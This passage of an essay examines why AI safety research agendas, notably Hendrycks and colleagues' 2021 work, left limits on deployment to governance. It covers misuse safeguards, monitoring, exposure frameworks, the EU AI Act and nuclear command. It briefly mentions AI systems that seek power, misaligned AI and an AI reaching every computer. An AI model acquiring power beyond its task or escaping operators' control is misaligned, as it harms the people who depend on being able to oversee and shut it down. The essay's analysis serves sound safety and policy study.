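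A safeguard can therefore encourage wider exposure, just as a levee encourages building on a flood plain. Whether it does more harm than good depends on what the developer would have done without it. If Anthropic would have kept Mythos restricted, a safeguard that permits a public release could increase misuse even if it blocks 99% of attempts. If competition would have pushed the company to release the model anyway, the same safeguard prevents almost all of the resulting misuse. A wider release also has benefits that the formula leaves out, including for defenders who previously lacked access.

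How firmly companies hold to the condition matters too. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin criticized Anthropic for revising its main safety policy to drop a commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended this change as another case where the company needed flexibility. The change weakens the argument that poor safeguards will keep a model off the market, because Anthropic is freer to decide that imperfect safeguards are good enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that competition can lead teams to cut corners on safety and ignore signs of trouble.

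Another worry is that safeguards create a false sense of security, which Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide partly addresses. They argue that no real system can be totally reliable, because there will always be adversaries and unforeseen dangers, so waiting for a perfect safeguard would mean having none. They recommend defence in depth, which means layering several imperfect defences so that one can stop what another misses, and continuing to raise reliability, for example from 99% to 99.9%. They also accept that naive attempts to improve safety can backfire, and want researchers to judge their work by whether it improves safety relative to capabilities.

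This answer works only if developers add safeguards to their other defences. A company that removes vetting because it has a better filter has replaced one layer of defence with another. Anthropic's October programme does the reverse by vetting security professionals and then blocking fewer of their requests. This may be sensible, since a filter that cannot distinguish defenders from attackers would block much of the defenders' work. But if an attacker passes the vetting, the weaker filter will block less of what they try to do.

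## Why did the research agenda leave limits on deployment largely to governance?

The most likely reason is the agenda's audience. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote it in 2021 for ML researchers and chose problems they could study by experiment. They considered policy work essential to safe deployment but did not try to plan it. Over the next two years, Hendrycks wrote with others for risk managers and policymakers, and this work gave limits on deployment much more attention. Governments have since imposed a few such limits, though they also rely heavily on monitoring.

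### The stated reasons

Hendrycks and colleagues define ML safety research as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme events. This definition gives researchers more reason to ask how people can use a system safely than whether they should use it for a particular task. But it doesn't rule out the second question, because keeping a system away from unsuitable tasks can make its adoption more beneficial overall.

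The research agenda's clearest statement on governance is in its section on systemic safety, which states that policy and governance work "will be integral to safe deployment". The section accepts that technical solutions have limitations, but it focuses on empirical ML research because its authors expect most readers to be technical ML researchers. They suggest that these readers could use their skills to make the setting around ML systems safer. Their two main examples, using ML to defend computers against attack and to improve leaders' forecasts and decisions, do not restrict what an ML system may do. The section also mentions tools for auditing the industry, which could help regulators.

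The agenda also ranks its 12 research problems by scoring each from one to three points on three factors. Importance is how much substantial progress on the problem would reduce risk, neglectedness is how little research others are doing on it, and tractability is how much progress researchers can expect to make. The table shows four of the problems.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
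|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Hidden functionality | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| ML for cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unintended consequences | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Anomaly detection is the only one of the 12 research problems with top marks for both importance and tractability, so a new researcher who followed the ranking had good reason to work on monitoring. Limits on deployment have no score because they are not on the list. Their absence doesn't show that the authors thought them unimportant, since the authors call the scores a rough sketch and say that the three factors do not define a strategy. They outline a strategy separately, and limits could fit under one of its four parts, which is to establish protocols and standards for safe development and deployment.

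Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that regulation and economic incentives alone can make ML safe. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep up with a competitor and pressured inspectors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. They add that strong safety rules almost always follow a catastrophe, and that lobbying or fear of foreign competitors may obstruct them. Research can help by making safety cheaper, which gives companies less reason to skimp on it and lets regulators set stricter but less intrusive standards.

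This is a good argument for safety research, but it fits awkwardly with leaving limits to governance. If regulators act late and under pressure, any limits that depend on them will also come late. One possible reply is that the agenda only warned against relying solely on regulation, and that researchers should therefore develop safeguards that companies can adopt voluntarily. But a company can also voluntarily withhold a tool from its agent, and researchers could help it decide which one.

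### Reasons the authors did not give

One possible reason is that research on limits produces fewer benchmarks, and so fewer papers. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a problem more likely to be tractable if researchers have measurable benchmarks for it and are making progress on them. Anomaly detection is easy to benchmark because a researcher can test a detector on thousands of normal and abnormal images and compare its score with those of other detectors. A decision about which tasks a hospital should keep away from an AI system is harder to score, and work on it may look more like policy than a contribution to ML.

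This can't be the whole explanation. The 2021 agenda includes two problems with the lowest tractability score: unintended consequences and value clarification, the latter of which means using AI to help people work out what they should value. If the agenda could include a project as hard to measure as automated moral philosophy, it could also have included research on limits.

Commercial interests are another possible reason. Two of the agenda's four authors worked at Google and OpenAI, and restricting a product can cost sales. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a similar pressure when they write that some people will want to deploy systems that acquire power because such systems would be more useful. But there is no direct evidence that commercial interests shaped the agenda. Its authors criticise companies for cutting corners on safety and invading users' privacy, and Hendrycks's later advice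 would restrict AI companies far more than monitoring would.

Timing may have mattered more. In 2021, few commercial products let a language model take actions on its own, and Hendrycks and colleagues discuss agent-like systems mainly as a future development. Because most models had no tools, it was less urgent to decide which ones an agent should have. Access control may also have looked like an engineering task that needed no new ML research, since computer security specialists had been working on it for decades.

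### Limits that the agenda already contains

The 2021 agenda contains several limits under headings other than governance, so calling limits a matter for governance is only partly accurate. Under alignment, Hendrycks and colleagues propose "minimally invasive" agents that prefer easily reversible actions and avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear. They also suggest teaching systems to obey constraints and act cautiously. The fail-safe policies that anomaly detectors trigger are limits too.

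Two passages in the agenda come close to ideas that developers now use to limit deployment. The section on calibration says that models should accurately assess their "domain of competence", the set of inputs they can handle. This resembles a car's operational design domain, but the agenda uses it to help a person decide when to override the model, whereas a carmaker could use it to prevent the driving system from starting outside that domain. The section on robustness says that a company may find a model easier to defend if it only lets people query the model instead of releasing it publicly. The agenda treats this restricted access as an assumption about attackers, though it could also be a safety measure itself.

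Most of the agenda's proposals train the model to limit its own actions. These limits hold only if the training works, but they can cover actions that nobody thought to forbid. Suppose a company lets an agent delete files so it can tidy a shared drive. A permission system would allow every deletion, but a cautious agent might stop before deleting the only copy of a contract.

Hendrycks and Mazeika come closer to treating limits as a research problem in their 2022 guide. Besides least privilege, they recommend separation of duties, so that no single agent can control or misuse a whole system. They also describe a research area called power aversion, which aims to make models avoid gaining more power than they need. They suggest that before an agent starts a task, other models could predict what kinds of power the task requires and how much. A company could use such a prediction to decide which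 permissions to grant. Work on these predictions would be ML research on least privilege, although the guide does not connect it with exposure.

### Advice for a different audience

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), which Hendrycks co-wrote, treats limits on deployment as a normal part of managing risk. It advises developers to consider releasing powerful models in phases, or letting people use them only through a controlled interface, while trying to detect misuse and other problems. It cites OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and controlled access to GPT-3, and Meta's decision to give full access to OPT-175B only to researchers for non-commercial work. It also suggests installing off switches in data centres before deploying a model, or even before training it.

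The guidance appeared in the same year as the guide that assigned exposure to monitoring, so Hendrycks did not overlook or reject limits. The two documents have different readers, and their recommendations depend partly on what those readers can do. A developer's risk managers can delay a release, which a doctoral student working on anomaly detection usually can't do.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, goes further. Its first suggestion for preventing people from losing control of AI is "Avoid the riskiest use cases". Until someone has conclusively demonstrated that AI systems are safe, companies should not be able to deploy them in high-risk settings. The paper gives two examples:

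- AI systems should refuse to pursue open-ended goals on their own if this requires a lot of interaction with the real world. The paper's example is a request to make as much money as possible.
- Companies should not deploy AI where shutting it down would be extremely costly or infeasible, such as in critical infrastructure.

The second rule concerns recovery from faults as much as exposure to hazards. If a power grid comes to depend on an AI system, its operators may be unable to switch the system off even after a monitor detects a fault, which would leave them with no acceptable response. The rule is very strict, however, because "critical infrastructure" covers both software that controls a reactor and software that schedules streetlight repairs. A test of how easily people could do without the system would separate these cases better than a test based on industry.

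The same paper recommends staged releases and suggests that developers could avoid training or deploying more powerful systems until current ones have proved safe over time. It says developers should have to present evidence that their plans are safe before they proceed. Its list of technical research on control covers making oversight models robust, making models honest, understanding models' inner workings, and finding and removing hidden functions. Limits on use appear in the paper's advice to companies and governments, while the research list still consists largely of ways to find hazards. This is the same division as in 2021, but the paper now covers both sides of it.

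### Exposure in its disaster-risk sense

Other researchers have kept exposure closer to its meaning in disaster planning. Three years before the agenda, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, applied the hazard, vulnerability and exposure equation to threats to humanity's survival. They call exposure the "reaction surface" between a hazard and a vulnerability. In their example, an earthquake endangers a city only if the city lies in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions could fail in an earthquake of that size.

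Liu and colleagues also classify exposures by how they arise. Some, such as exposure to asteroids, come from living on Earth. Others result directly or indirectly from arrangements people made for some other purpose, and a few are intentional. Their table lists AI as an indirect exposure, along with nuclear power and synthetic biology. On this view, a society exposes itself to AI hazards through how it decides to use AI, and detecting the hazards would not change those decisions.

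People may have good reasons to accept exposure. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, some people argued for abandoning the city, but the US government spent billions on rebuilding it and encouraged residents to return, although it knew the city would remain unsafe. Liu and colleagues don't criticise people who stay in such places because of their culture, history or livelihoods. They conclude that societies sometimes choose exposure over safety, and that exposure caused by people calls for better governance and coordination. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts makes a similar choice on a smaller scale, and an ML researcher has no special authority to make it for the company.

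The research agenda's categories are too loose to settle where any one measure belongs. AI appears in the table of exposures, while misaligned AI also appears in the table of vulnerabilities. According to the agenda, some hazards would also be so large that reducing exposure would hardly help. For example, if an AI system could reach every computer on Earth, keeping it out of one hospital would protect that hospital very little.

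*Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C$^2$AIRA)* (2023), a review of AI risk assessment frameworks, likewise defines exposure as the people, property and systems located "within zones affected by AI-related hazards". It also reports that existing frameworks rely mainly on questionnaires and checklists, which depend on the assessor's judgement, and calls for more objective tools. Building tools to measure an AI system's reach is a technical problem, even if a regulator uses the results.

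Some legal scholars have borrowed from climate science. *AI Risk Assessment* (2024) proposes combining the EU's AI Act with the IPCC's framework for climate risk. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) takes the same approach and adds a fourth term, response, to hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Response means the existing measures that counteract or reduce the risk, and monitoring would fit most naturally there. Exposure could include rights as well as people and property, so an applicant's right to equal treatment would be exposed when an employer uses AI to sort applications. After estimating the risk, the assessor applies a balancing test to decide whether the use is acceptable. Separating exposure from response makes it easier to notice when a company has added a monitor without changing how many people its system affects.

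The difference in vocabulary matters less than it may seem, since an organisation can limit a system's use whatever it calls the result. *The Missing Variable* (2025) raises the more basic objection that no term in Hendrycks's version of the risk equation explicitly covers how people, organisations and technology affect one another. That omission matters for both monitoring and limits. For example, a company's written rules may give its agent read-only access while its staff share a password that lets the agent do much more.

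### What the EU AI Act limits

The EU's AI Act is the best-known law that limits how people may use AI. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), it defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so it has no separate term for exposure. But many of its rules depend on where and for what purpose someone uses a system. They range from very light requirements for minimal-risk uses to bans. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes this range as an attempt to balance precaution against unnecessary burdens on innovation.

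The version the EU adopted in 2024 bans eight practices, including social scoring, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, using AI to infer people's emotions at work or school. These bans have applied since February 2025. They lower exposure directly, because an employee whose company obeys the law is not exposed to emotion-recognition software, however accurate it is.

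A longer list of high-risk uses remains legal under conditions. It covers areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and border control, as well as AI safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The conditions include keeping automatic logs and designing the system so that a person can oversee it, detect anomalies and stop it. The law therefore relies on monitoring for most of the uses it classes as dangerous, including some in infrastructure that Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted to keep free of AI.

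These conditions were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The bans are simpler to apply than the high-risk rules, which companies need technical standards to follow. Those standards were running late. This gives some support to the view that limits are more direct, but the comparison is uneven because the EU banned only a few practices, which many companies had no plans to use.

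*AI Risk Assessment* objects that the Act classifies systems by broad area of use and lacks a clear method for judging risk in specific situations. Suppose a university uses a program to mark the entrance exams of 50,000 applicants, and a single teacher uses the same program to mark practice essays. Both uses concern education, but the first could do lasting harm to far more people. The paper recommends assessing realistic scenarios instead. This would match limits to actual exposure more closely than a fixed list of uses does. But a fixed list is harder to dispute, while each new assessment takes time and money, and companies might describe their scenarios too favourably.

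The Act also does little to limit the kind of use that raised the most concern in the 2021 agenda. Its bans mainly protect people's rights, and it doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Nuclear weapons and critical infrastructure

Nuclear weapons are the military case in which governments have most clearly accepted a limit on AI's autonomy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends that nuclear-armed countries keep making clear that a human must always decide whether to launch. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both commitments are political, and neither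 gives other countries a way to check compliance.

A rule that only a person may order a launch also allows AI to be used earlier in the process. Liu and colleagues describe how US nuclear forces rely on fallible early-warning systems while keeping the option to launch as soon as a warning arrives. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president might have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. The rule prevents a machine from ordering a launch, but a person could still order one because of a machine's mistake.

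For civilian infrastructure, the most specific limits are advisory, so operators don't break the law just by ignoring them. Besides their 2026 advice to keep AI agents to low-risk tasks, CISA and agencies in several other countries published principles in December 2025 for using AI with operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. They advise that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions there. This is similar to the 2023 advice on critical infrastructure but narrower, since operators may still use AI for other work.

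### Should ML researchers study limits too?

The strongest reason to leave limits to governance is that they involve choices about other people's risks and benefits. If a hospital stops using an AI advice line, some patients avoid bad advice and others wait longer for a nurse. Researchers can estimate both effects, but they have no mandate to decide which matters more. A government can also apply a limit to every company at once, which prevents users from moving to a less careful provider. The agenda's readers had skills that governments lacked, so it was reasonable to ask them to build detectors rather than draft laws.

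That argument applies to the decision to impose a limit, but it doesn't show that decision-makers already have the tools they need. Researchers would still have to find out which permissions a task requires, how far an agent's actions can spread, and whether software can detect that a conversation has moved outside its permitted subject. These questions resemble the 2021 agenda's questions about monitoring.

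Some limits on deployment could even have benchmarks. For example, researchers could give an agent 100 office tasks and gradually remove its permissions. It might complete 95 tasks with 20 permissions, 93 with eight and 60 with four. The first 12 permissions removed would then have allowed only two more tasks, while giving the agent access to many more of the company's records. Researchers could compare methods of choosing permissions by how many tasks the agent still completes and how many records it can reach. The company or a regulator would then know how many tasks a limit rules out, but would still have to decide whether those two tasks were worth the extra exposure.

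The agenda's own case for starting early supports this kind of work. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions occur early in a system's development. The choice of what an agent connects to is often one of these decisions. Once a company has built a product around full access to its customers' email, a regulator that wants to restrict that access has to ask for a redesign.

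Concentrating on technical fixes may also weaken governance. Liu and colleagues worry that policymakers who lack the will for harder changes could seize on a simple solution, such as subsidising technical AI safety research. A government that funded better monitors might think it had dealt with the problem and leave the riskiest uses unrestricted. Liu and colleagues do not show that this has happened, and the AI Act is some evidence against it, since the EU banned several uses while relying on monitoring for others.

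Newer agendas divide the work differently. Ziosi and colleagues list open problems in managing the risks of frontier AI and identify who is best placed to work on each, including developers, regulators, standards bodies and researchers. Several groups can share a problem, so regulators can decide on a limit on deployment while researchers work on it too. The document doesn't propose solutions, and the research still needs funding.

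Hendrycks and Mazeika give a further reason to develop limits before anyone needs them. Quoting the economist Milton Friedman, they argue that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas "lying around". They hope that when a crisis comes, anomaly detection will be simple and reliable enough to include in regulation. The same reasoning applies to limits. If researchers had already tested ways to restrict only the most dangerous uses, US officials might have chosen something narrower in June 2026 than barring all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
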